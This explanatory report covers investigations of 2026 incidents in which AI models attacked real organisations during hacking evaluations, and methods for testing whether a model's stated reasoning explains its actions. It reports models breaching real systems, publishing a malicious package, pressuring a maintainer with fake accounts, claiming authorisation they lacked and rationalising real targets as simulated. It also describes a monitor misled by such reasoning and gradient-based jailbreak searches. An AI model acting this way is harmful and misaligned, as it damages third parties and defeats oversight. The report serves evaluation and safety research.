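Anthropic began reviewing its hacking tests on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic's model, Claude, could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23 and by July 24 had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations. It published the results on July 30, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was the second major AI lab that month to disclose real attacks by its models.

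The search mattered because nobody else had reported the break-ins. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed the break-in. The transcripts had been available since the runs took place, the earliest in April, but no one had searched them for this problem.

Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. It scanned the missing set and found a fourth incident, from January. The July search had therefore missed the earliest of the four known incidents. Its recall was at most 75%, and lower if other incidents remain undiscovered.

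All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task. In four runs of another exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to reach more of that company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application,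 but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, many tests unrelated to hacking, training runs, and logs from subagents, which do work assigned by another agent. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

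The four incidents comprised seven runs, so fewer than one in a million of the transcripts flagged by the initial scan belonged to one of them. That rate is acceptable for a first stage. Web addresses are common in transcripts and usually harmless, but an agent that attacks a real website will almost always leave one behind. By accepting millions of false alarms, Anthropic made the first stage less likely to discard a real incident.

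Finding the four known incidents again was a useful but small test of recall. A scan that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The test was also easier than a search for unknown incidents, because Anthropic knew about these four when it designed the scan.

The total of four also depends on the scope of the search. It excludes an incident that UK AISI reported from its own testing of Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to assess that incident separately. A scan for internet access would also provide little information about an agent that did something harmful inside its own container.

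### What it means to find nothing

About 472 million transcripts did not pass the initial scan. Reading 300 of them, chosen at random, and finding no incident would not show that the rest contain none.

As with failed replays, the chance of finding nothing in n random transcripts is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the share that contain an incident. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

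p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, this gives 0.99%, and the quick approximation 3/n gives 1%. If the true share were above 0.99%, a reader would find at least one incident in more than 95% of such samples.

The upper bound of 0.99% of 472 million is about 4.7 million, so the sample cannot rule out millions of missed incidents. The bound isn't an estimate, and the real number could be zero. Reading 300 clean transcripts provides very little evidence about events that happen once in a million runs or less.

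Reading more transcripts lowers the bound slowly. With 3,000 clean transcripts, it falls to about 470,000 incidents, and with 300,000 it is still about 4,700. Getting it below 1,000 would require reading about 1.4 million transcripts. At ten minutes each, that is well over a century of work for one person, and many transcripts from hacking tests take far longer to read.

The bound also assumes that readers recognise every incident they see. If they miss half, the bound roughly doubles, to about 9.4 million. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors of long research transcripts did little better than chance at spotting sabotage.

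A smaller, better-chosen set makes sampling more useful. If a developer can show that only 141,006 runs had any route to the internet, 300 clean transcripts reduce the bound to about 1,400 incidents. If ten incidents were among those runs, the developer would have to read about 36,500 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is a lot of work but possible, particularly with AI assistance. But the developer has to be right about which runs could reach the internet, and Anthropic's missing set shows how easily such a list can be incomplete.

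Anthropic's best evidence that few incidents remain is therefore that an agent can't attack a real website without contacting it, and the contact normally leaves an address in the transcript. This argument covers all 472 million transcripts, which random reading can't. It fails if the transcript is incomplete or false, or if the scan doesn't recognise the form in which the address appears. The developer could test for these failures directly on a sample, for example by using network logs to find runs that contacted the internet and checking how many the scan flags.

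### AI agents as readers

Wijk and colleagues had far fewer transcripts than Anthropic but much harder questions, such as why the agents had joined the attack and whether they had tried to deceive anyone. They gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large groups of subagents. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI over six days, or roughly $300 per transcript, though that total also covered analysis of the message board.

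Much of the work was twelve scans of all the transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for agents that had tried to warn a human about the attack. For every scan, the model listed the most relevant entries in each stretch of transcript, explained what was happening and rated each entry's importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of others, looked up some of the surrounding transcript and wrote a report. In the scan for warnings, it found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered telling someone, but none in which an agent did.

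The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which gave Wijk and colleagues a new reading problem. They found the reports hard to understand and often poor at highlighting the most important findings. For several scans, they had no time to read or use much of the analysis. They checked what they could by hand, but an excerpt from a transcript or the message board often made little sense without a lot of context, so they had to accept much of the agents' work on trust.

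Some mistakes went unnoticed for a long time. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing an early version of a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators expect that other errors remain. They think a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written much more useful reports.

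GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face, with an inaccurate, harmless-sounding description. GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. This kind of error is more serious than random noise because it always favours the agent under investigation. If it happens often, a large set of summaries will make the agents appear more innocent than they were, and reading more summaries won't correct it.

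GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, because it was the model behind about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. Using a different model to read the transcripts might have been safer, or at least having one check a sample of the work might have helped.

A language-model monitor at Anthropic had a similar weakness. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written that its environment was simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, leaving only the prompts, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

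Without the reasoning, the monitor would have missed the incident involving the internal research model. The model's reasoning described the harm it was causing, and the monitor flagged nothing when given only the tool calls and results. A tester can therefore run the scan twice, with and without the reasoning, and have a person review any transcript on which the results differ. This doubles the cost, but it would have brought both incidents to someone's attention.

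Wijk and colleagues reply to such concerns that, without AI assistance, a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. A simple calculation supports this claim. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, they would contain nearly a billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them once.

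Their reply justifies using the agents, but some findings are still more reliable than others. If an agent reports that someone posted a stolen credential, an investigator can open the transcript at that point and check within minutes. Checking a report that no agent ever managed to delete a message requires repeating the search. Findings that something never happened depend on the searching agents' recall, which is what the investigators were least able to measure. One way to estimate recall is to insert a few known examples into the transcripts and count how many the agents find.

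### Annotations that link to their source

A summary is much easier to check if each statement links to the part of the transcript that supports it. Wijk and colleagues had their agents build tools for navigating a transcript using notes on its key events. A reader who could open the malicious code change beside its description would have seen that the two did not match, even if the summary was wrong.

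*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a viewer of this kind. The researchers studied agents that search software for security flaws and wanted to know how much effort the agents spent on decoys, pieces of harmless code added to look vulnerable. A language model labelled each step of a run as related to a decoy, unrelated or impossible to judge.

The labelling rules make the results easier to check. When the model marks a step as related to a decoy, it must quote a short excerpt from the agent's reasoning at that step. It can't use a file name in a tool's output as evidence of what the agent was thinking. If a step has no visible reasoning, the model must mark it as impossible to judge, so that missing data doesn't count as a negative result.

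In the viewer, a reviewer can select a step and see the command, the agent's recorded message, the label and the code that the command returned. In one run of 30 tool calls, the model linked steps 22 and 25. At step 22, the agent read a decoy function and a second function that the decoy called. At step 25, it inspected the checks inside the second function. The reviewer can read both steps and decide whether the later one followed from the earlier one.

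A single accurate quotation can misrepresent a longer run. At step 15 of 300, the agent wrote that it should ignore the decoys, then planned to inspect some of them later in the same message. At step 204, it wondered whether they were the intended targets. At step 205, it dismissed them again, and at step 206 it searched for a function that one of them used. A summary that accurately quoted step 15 could give the impression that the agent had recognised the decoys early and ignored them. A reviewer who saw the labels for all 300 steps would notice that the agent kept returning to them.

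Source links mainly help reviewers catch false positives, because a reviewer can open a labelled step and check the label. Steps the model missed have no label, so to find them reviewers also have to read some unlabelled steps, preferably chosen at random so that they can estimate how many the model missed in total.

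## Whether an attacker's recorded reasoning explains what it did

In the secret-word run, the attacker noted that the chatbot might not recognise the word in another form, then asked for a poem whose first letters spelled it. An engineer reading the log could easily conclude that it explains why the attacker asked for a poem. She would be assuming that the reason stated in the log produced the request.

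She can confirm from the log that the note came before the message, but not that the note caused it. The attacker model may have been trained on many accounts of similar games, and it might have generated the request for a poem whatever it had written beforehand.

There is a good argument for her view, since each token a model writes depends on the text before it, so the note was among the inputs to the request for a poem. But so were the two refusals, the instructions and everything else in the attacker's context, and the note may have made little difference. Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the action. Researchers usually test it by changing the reasoning or the situation and seeing whether the action changes.

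### Plans, later explanations, summaries and computation

A plan written before an action can influence it, because the plan is part of the model's input when it generates the action. Anthropic numbers each passage of reasoning in its incident transcripts by the action that follows it, so the reasoning for action 100 is what the model wrote between actions 99 and 100. An analyst can then compare each plan with what the model did next.

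An explanation requested afterwards can't have influenced the action. If the engineer asks the attacker model at the end of the run why it chose a poem, the model generates an answer that fits the transcript. Another model given the same transcript could generate an equally plausible one. The answer may contain something the model left out of its plan, but it has to be checked separately.

If a provider returns only a summary of the reasoning, an investigator can't read the text the model worked from, and a short summary may omit the hesitations she most wants to see. At action 81 of the run in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the model noted that the site's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". Before the next action, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack on real systems and not okay, then decided that it was fairly confident the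 internet was simulated. A summary stating only that the model took its environment to be simulated would be accurate, but it would omit the model's doubts and its judgment that a real upload would not be okay.

An attacker model produces both its reasoning and its actions through a vast number of arithmetic operations. The chain of thought is only the part of this computation that comes out as text, so the model can write a plan that looks sincere but leaves out some of what affected its choice.

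The provider and the terms of access determine how much of the recorded reasoning a tester receives. OpenAI gave the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack its agents' full recorded reasoning. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, UK AISI could analyse Mythos 5's raw chain of thought, and Anthropic has published the transcript of the PyPI run. A tester who receives only summaries can still compare stated plans with actions, but she can't restart the model with one sentence of its reasoning changed, because she doesn't have the original text.

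### Attackers without verbal reasons

Not every automated attacker writes a plan. A gradient-based search works with a copy of the target whose internal numbers the software can read. The tester chooses a reply y that would count as a success, such as one that begins with the secret word, and the software measures how far a prompt x is from producing it:

L(x) = −ln p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the target gives reply y to prompt x. The gradient indicates how small changes to the prompt would affect L. The software uses it to choose promising replacements for individual tokens, then tries them and keeps the best. If a replacement raises the probability from 1% to 10%, L falls from 4.6 to 2.3. The finished prompt may look like a random string.

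For this attacker, the goal, the candidates and their scores fully explain why the software chose the prompt, but not why the target responds to it. To investigate that, a tester could replace the tokens one at a time and see which replacements change the response. She could also ask a language model what the string means, but the model would be inventing an answer, because the search didn't use any such meaning to choose the tokens.

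Reinforcement learning trains an attacker by trial and error. The attacker receives a numerical reward when an attack succeeds, and training makes rewarded choices more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An explanation of the attacker's behaviour has to cover what the training rewarded and how the policy's choices vary with the situation. If a policy nearly always requests a poem after two refusals, for example, the tester can change the number of refusals, their wording or the subject of the game to find out which of these the choice depends on.

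Some of these policies are language models that write out their reasoning. If the reward depends only on success, training reinforces any reasoning that leads to success, whether or not it describes the model's choices accurately. The written reasoning is then useful evidence about the strategy, but it needs the same tests as any other stated reason.

Recorded reasoning is easiest to test when the attacker is a language model that states a strategy, because its stated reason can be used to predict its behaviour. If the attacker asked for a poem because it thought the chatbot might not recognise a disguised word, it should be less likely to ask for one after the chatbot has recognised such a word.

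### Tests with a planted hint

Researchers often measure faithfulness by planting an influence that they control. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual design. A model answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask the question again with an extra line, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is a random choice from the options that the model did not pick. If the model switches to B, they examine whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In this kind of test, the faithfulness rate is

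F = switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

The best-known results from 2025 came from Anthropic. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention what had driven their answers, with faithfulness rates as low as 25% for some types of hint.

That figure covers only the questions where the model switched to the hinted answer, so it doesn't estimate how often the model's reasoning is wrong in general. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 questions, the model switches to the hinted answer on 200, and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those. The rate is 25% of the 200 switches. Some of those switches may also be due to chance, and researchers can estimate how many by asking the questions again without the hint. If the model then picks the hinted option on 3% of the 1,000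 questions, about 30 of the 200 switches would have happened anyway, and in those cases the reasoning was right not to mention the hint.

Counting mentions can also mislead because a model may bring up the hint only when checking its finished answer, which doesn't show that the hint influenced it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, since an account that leaves out one influence may still include steps that helped produce the answer. The experiments used three small and medium-sized models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, so the argument is stronger as a criticism of counting mentions than as evidence about today's attackers.

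The findings also depend on which text the researchers search. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* separates the thinking tokens, which a model writes before it answers, from the answer that the user sees. A model may acknowledge a hint in its thinking but not in its answer. If the provider withholds the thinking, a tester who has only the answers would then wrongly conclude that the model had concealed the hint.

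*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study that changed the reasoning itself. Researchers cut Claude models' reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after half its reasoning is removed, that half probably wasn't needed. Changing the reasoning comes closer to testing the engineer's claim that the stated reason produced the action.

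Results differ by model and task. One of the studies that *Lie to Me* reviews found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models without a reasoning stage, but it used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. A low score on planted hints is therefore a reason to check a particular transcript rather than dismiss it. A hacking run may also differ from these tests in having thousands of actions, no planted hint and no single correct answer.

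### Anthropic's account of what Mythos 5 believed

The PyPI run became an unusually thorough test of whether a model's stated reason explains what it did. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real systems it reached as simulated. Anthropic wrote in its July post that Claude believed the package registry was part of the simulation, and judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure of the model to act as its developers intend.

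Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) said the company should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers now think that Mythos 5 was reckless about possible harm and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task, which they call biased reasoning.

The researchers tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence by showing each tool output from the run, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate instance of the same model and asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The separate instances judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of actions. It described the outputs as part of the simulation for 72% of actions and ignored the issue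 for the other 27%.

The 1% consists of three cases. Three is about 0.2% of the run's roughly 1,880 actions, so the percentage must refer to a smaller set of around 270, which Anthropic does not define. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the gap between 1% and 79% is so large, but applying the 1% to the run's total actions would overstate the number of cases.

More importantly, the two figures measure different things. The separate instances had to answer a question about realism, while the model in the run only had to do its task. That model had also read in its prompt that it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to expect a simulation. The comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system, but not how much of the gap came from bias and how much from the different instructions.

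A similar comparison for the internal research model avoids part of this problem, because it covers a stretch of the run in which the model was already considering whether the internet was real. In its reasoning, the model counted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. Separate instances judged 66% of the same evidence to point to a real system. So even when the model was addressing the right question, it judged the evidence differently from instances that hadn't spent hours on the task. When the researchers replayed this stretch, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so its original conclusion was not a rare outcome.

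### Follow-up questions

The researchers ask a follow-up question by cutting the transcript at a chosen point, adding a message from a human and letting the model reply. This simulates interrupting the run. It doesn't affect the original run, so they can ask the same question at hundreds of points.

They used this method to track Mythos 5's answers about whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, around action 70, it acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400, even though the model had gained evidence in the meantime that the systems were real.

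The answers also changed after the harness replaced the earlier part of the conversation with a summary to save space. It did this twice during the run. After the second replacement, acknowledgements rose from near zero to about 40%, then settled around 30%. Mythos 5's stated belief apparently depended on its context, including its own earlier statements, as well as on the systems it was interacting with.

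Two smaller effects are consistent with this. When the researchers described the reply as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, acknowledgements of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Acknowledgements were also slightly less common just after dangerous actions (13%) than after other actions (17%), but a difference that small is weak evidence.

When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and claimed the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its activity in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it would proceed at those odds, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2%, although nothing about the target had changed. At least one of two contradictory answers can't be an honest report of what the model believed,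 but the contradiction alone doesn't show which.

The main limitation of follow-up questions is that their wording affects the replies. Anthropic found that asking "What's going on?" often produced a different reply than asking "Are you connected to the real internet?" A pointed question may draw out information the model had left out, or it may suggest the answer.

A model that admits fault when questioned after an attack may not have seen the problem during the attack. The researchers told the internal research model that it had treated evidence of a simulation as decisive and explained away evidence of a real system, then asked whether this was biased. It conceded at least some bias in every reply. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, initially claimed to have authorisation in 75% of replies. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered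 a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not. In both cases the question contained most of the accusation, so the replies show only that the models could see the problem once someone pointed it out.

### Editing the transcript

Editing a transcript and resampling what the model does next tests a stated reason without relying on the model's account of itself. If Mythos 5 continued because it thought the environment was simulated, strong evidence that the environment was real should have made it stop more often. The researchers added such evidence shortly before chosen actions, restarted the model and had another language model grade what it did next. The table shows some of Anthropic's results.

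| Model and stated reason | Edit to the transcript | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5: the internet is simulated | Evidence of a real system, before action 67 | Statements that the target may be real rose from 11% to 88%; actions outside the test environment stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5: the internet is simulated | A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | Uploads by the original route fell to 0% |
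| Opus 4.7: the real company is part of the exercise | A record showing that the company's web address was years old | Share of replays that acted against the company went from 69% to 67% |
| Opus 4.7: the real company is part of the exercise | A banner forbidding access | The share fell to 23% |
| Opus 4.7: the real company is part of the exercise | A note from the operator prohibiting access | The share fell to 0% |
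| Internal research model: its targets belong to the exercise | A sentence in its own reasoning stating that the situation was real | Share of replays in which it stopped rose from 5.5% to 100% |

In this test, Opus 4.7's stated reason seems to have described fairly accurately what the attack depended on. The model had written that the company was real but in scope for the exercise. If this was why it attacked, evidence that the company was real should have made no difference, while evidence that the attack was unauthorised should have stopped it. Both predictions were correct. The reason was still a bad one, because the model never checked whether it had permission.

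Mythos 5's stated reason, that it was in a simulation, explained its behavior much less well. At action 67, just before it committed to its plan, the added evidence made the model far more likely to write that the target might be real, but it acted outside the test environment about as often as before. In one replay it wrote that it was looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". If the model had acted because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made it act outside the test environment less often.

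The belief still had some effect, because Mythos 5 stopped uploading by the original route when it was told outright that the host was real. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead. It may have needed near certainty before stopping, or it may have treated the added statement as a kind of warning. Its reasoning in the original run doesn't show which.

The research model's result shows why the engineer's argument is harder to assess than it first appears. One sentence in the model's reasoning completely changed its behaviour. A sentence asserting a simulation had the opposite effect, and the model stopped in none of the replays. The written reasoning therefore influences what this model does. But the researchers wrote those sentences, so the experiment doesn't show why the model wrote its own sentence about a simulation in the original run. A reason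 may lead to an action and still result from the model's tendency to finish the task.

The researchers found one likely influence that Mythos 5's reasoning didn't mention. They inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A reader of the plans alone would not have learned how much the timing mattered. The researchers suspect a momentum effect, in which the model continues a course of action largely because it has already begun. A recent instruction may also carry more weight than an older one, whatever the model has been doing.

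A line inserted in these experiments may not look like anything the real environment would produce, and in the longer replays another Claude model had to invent the tool outputs. Restarting halfway also leaves the earlier harmful actions in the context, which may encourage further harmful actions. Anthropic is most confident in comparisons between versions of a transcript, because an error in the grading model is likely to affect all versions similarly. The difference between 69% and 23% for Opus 4.7 is therefore better evidence than either figure alone.

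### Reading the model's activations

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. If they contained signs of doubt while the written reasoning expressed confidence, that would suggest the reasoning was incomplete. Anthropic's researchers used two tools to look for such signs.

A natural language autoencoder turns a model's activations into a paragraph of ordinary language. For 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's text indicated that the environment was real. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page for the payment company Stripe, while the autoencoder's text described a real Stripe page. It is hard to know whether 19% is high without a comparable rate for passages about other subjects.

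The template lens, or T-lens, compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word in a large body of text. Words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched set of other sentences. The difference is small, and it is hard to tell from a single word's score what the model was uncertain about.

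The autoencoder also produced text about rationalisation for 103 of 2,430 follow-up answers (about 4%) in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless. An answer counted only if the signal appeared in at least three of five attempts. One of these texts described the model as building a justification for continuing. The model's visible answer also argued for continuing, so the autoencoder may have been describing that answer rather than a hidden motive.

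Anthropic warns that the autoencoder's output can include made-up details, and treats both sets of results as inconclusive on their own. The results matter mainly because they match the answers to the follow-up questions. An outside tester usually can't repeat this analysis, because it requires access to the model's internals.

### UK AISI's replications

A later investigation by UK AISI provides a check from outside the company. In its own hacking tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) built simulated copies of the test and studied what the model did in them.

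According to the Indian Express, the researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. This separates the model's actions from its answers to questions about them. When the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attacks did not fall.

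Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. They found similar behavior in models from other providers, though it was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

The edited summary's failure seems to conflict with the PyPI experiment, where explicitly stating that the host was real stopped the uploads. But the two tests involved different attacks and put the information in different places. The PyPI statement appeared in the latest tool output, and the scope reminders also worked best when they were recent. Recency could explain the difference, but testing this would require an experiment that put the same sentence in different positions.

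Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the same events, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from one point in the transcript, it attacked 83% of the time, while three other models attacked between 0% and 13% of the time in similar conditions. If the recorded situation and the reasoning up to that point were enough to explain the attack, the other models should have attacked much more often. Part of the explanation must therefore be something about Mythos 5 itself that the transcript can't show.

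When Mythos 5 wrote in a simulated copy of an incident that its targets were simulated, it was right, even if its justification was poor. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the behaviour as important evidence anyway. Their advice is sensible because the same kind of reasoning accompanied attacks on real people in the original incidents.

### Why investigators still read the reasoning

After these experiments, Anthropic's researchers still trust the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions more than any other method, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Resampling and activation analysis depend heavily on their setup and leave more room for interpretation. This trust is consistent with Anthropic having just withdrawn its claim that the model believed what it wrote, because Anthropic did not withdraw the transcript itself.

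Without the recorded reasoning, the researchers would also have had little idea which of the roughly 1,880 actions to test. They chose action 67 for an experiment because Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan there, and they learned from its reasoning at action 82 that it had considered and rejected the possibility of a real attack. In five other places, the model responded to signs of a real environment by noting that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated. None of these passages came just before a harmful action, so they are weak evidence of indifference to harm.

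Reasoning doesn't have to be fully faithful to help a monitor, and even fully faithful reasoning can mislead it. *Lie to Me* cites work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone can detect important behaviour by reading the reasoning. At Anthropic, Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor, but the research model's reasoning alerted the same monitor to a real attack.

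A stated reason is therefore a good leading hypothesis. It usually takes less work to test than one the investigator has to invent, and it sometimes holds up when tested, as it did with Opus 4.7. The July post was wrong to report the hypothesis as a finding.

### Testing the reason for the poem

The engineer can do the same with the secret-word run. She restarts the attacker after the second refusal, changes one thing at a time and counts how often it asks for a poem or some other disguised form of the word.

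| Change | Result that would support the stated reason | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the note about another form and stop the attacker from writing a new one | Fewer requests for a disguised form | No change |
| Replace the note with one that recommends another appeal to urgency | More appeals to urgency | Still mostly poems |
| Have the chatbot add to its refusal that it recognises the word in any form, including first letters | Fewer requests for a disguised form | No change |
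| Change an irrelevant detail, such as the time at which the game begins | No change | A large change |

Changing the chatbot's refusal is the most informative test of the stated reason, because it removes what the reason depends on. Removing the note tests only whether the written sentence had an effect. If the requests continue without it, the stated reason could still be correct, because the attacker could have had the same idea without writing it down. Changing an irrelevant detail is a control. If it alters the results as much as the other changes do, the attacker is probably reacting to any edit.

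She also needs enough restarts. Suppose the attacker requests a disguised form in 62 of 100 restarts with the original refusal and 58 of 100 with the new one. The difference is 4 percentage points, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is

0.04 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.58 × 0.42/100) ≈ 0.04 ± 0.14

The true effect could range from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 10. This is weak evidence for the stated reason, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. If the number had instead fallen from 62 to 15, the interval would be a fall of about 35 to 59 points, and she could reasonably report that the attacker's choice depended on whether it expected the chatbot to recognise the word.

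Even then, other influences may have contributed. The attacker's opening plan mentioned a word puzzle before the chatbot had refused anything, so she would also want to restart the run without that line. She can run these tests only while she has access to the same version of the attacker. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no such access to the main model. They could report the reasons the agents wrote down, compare them with what the agents did and look for contradictions, but they could not change a sentence and see whether the attack would still have happened.

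## Summarising attack records for the people who own the risk

The risk owner is the person accountable for accepting, reducing or refusing a given risk, and she decides whether the chatbot goes into service. An engineer who doubts an attacker's stated reason can edit the transcript and restart the model a hundred times, but the risk owner usually has only a few minutes and a summary. Her decision therefore depends heavily on what the tester included in the summary and how the tester calculated the numbers.

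### What the risk owner has to decide

After a red-team result, a risk owner can release the system, restrict it (for example, by taking away one of its tools), have someone fix the weakness first, accept the weakness, or order another test because the evidence is too weak. Help Net Security warns that companies with automated red-teaming need someone responsible for deciding which findings to fix, which to accept and which are scoring errors. The table lists what the risk owner needs from the summary to make these decisions.

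| Item in the summary | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Tested version and scope | She releases a version that nobody tested |
| Attacker effort | She mistakes a weak attack for a strong system |
| Result with its uncertainty | She treats a rough estimate as exact |
| Consequence | She fixes a frequent nuisance before a rare disaster |
| Affected control | Nobody knows what to fix or whose job it is |
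| Untested areas | She assumes that whatever the summary omits is safe |
| Links to the transcripts | She can't check any of the other items |

Attacker effort includes which attacker the tester used. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs in which AI agents attacked the same vulnerable target. The rate of full exploitation ranged from 25% with one attacker model to 85% with another. A risk owner who saw only the 25% figure would badly underestimate the danger.

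The meaning of a failed attack also depends on how well the attack separates risky systems from acceptable ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this with examples. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time against a risky system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single failure makes the odds that the system is risky nine times lower. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, a failure doesn't help the tester tell which kind of system they have. A tester who reports that an attack failed should therefore add how often the same attack succeeds against other systems.

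### What a success rate means

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the term "attack success rate" is misleading because published rates usually give the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. If each of 20 independent attempts has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. A tester could therefore correctly report a success rate of 5% per attempt or 64% per goal from the same test. The 5% rate is more useful to a risk owner who worries about one-off misuse, and the 64% rate to one who worries about a persistent attacker.

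A risk owner can't convert between the per-attempt and per-goal success rates without knowing how the successes are spread over the goals. With 20 attempts per goal, an average success rate of 5% per attempt is compatible with a per-goal rate anywhere from 5%, if one goal in twenty always succeeds and the rest never do, to 64%, if every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success.

The tester also has to define what counts as one attempt. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts an adaptive attack that makes several passes as one trial with a fixed budget, not as several independent attacks. By that rule, the secret-word run is one attempt, not three.

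Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have similar results, so a large number of runs may contain less information than it seems to. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) analyses 15,960 attack runs from only 266 pairs of tasks, an average of 60 runs per pair. In 84.9% of the runs that ended in an unsafe action, the attack had reached the agent through a service's reply, and in the rest through a local file. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that share would be about 84.2% to 85.6%. The researchers resampled whole tasks instead of single runs and got 80.1% to 89.4%, more than six times as wide.

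### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

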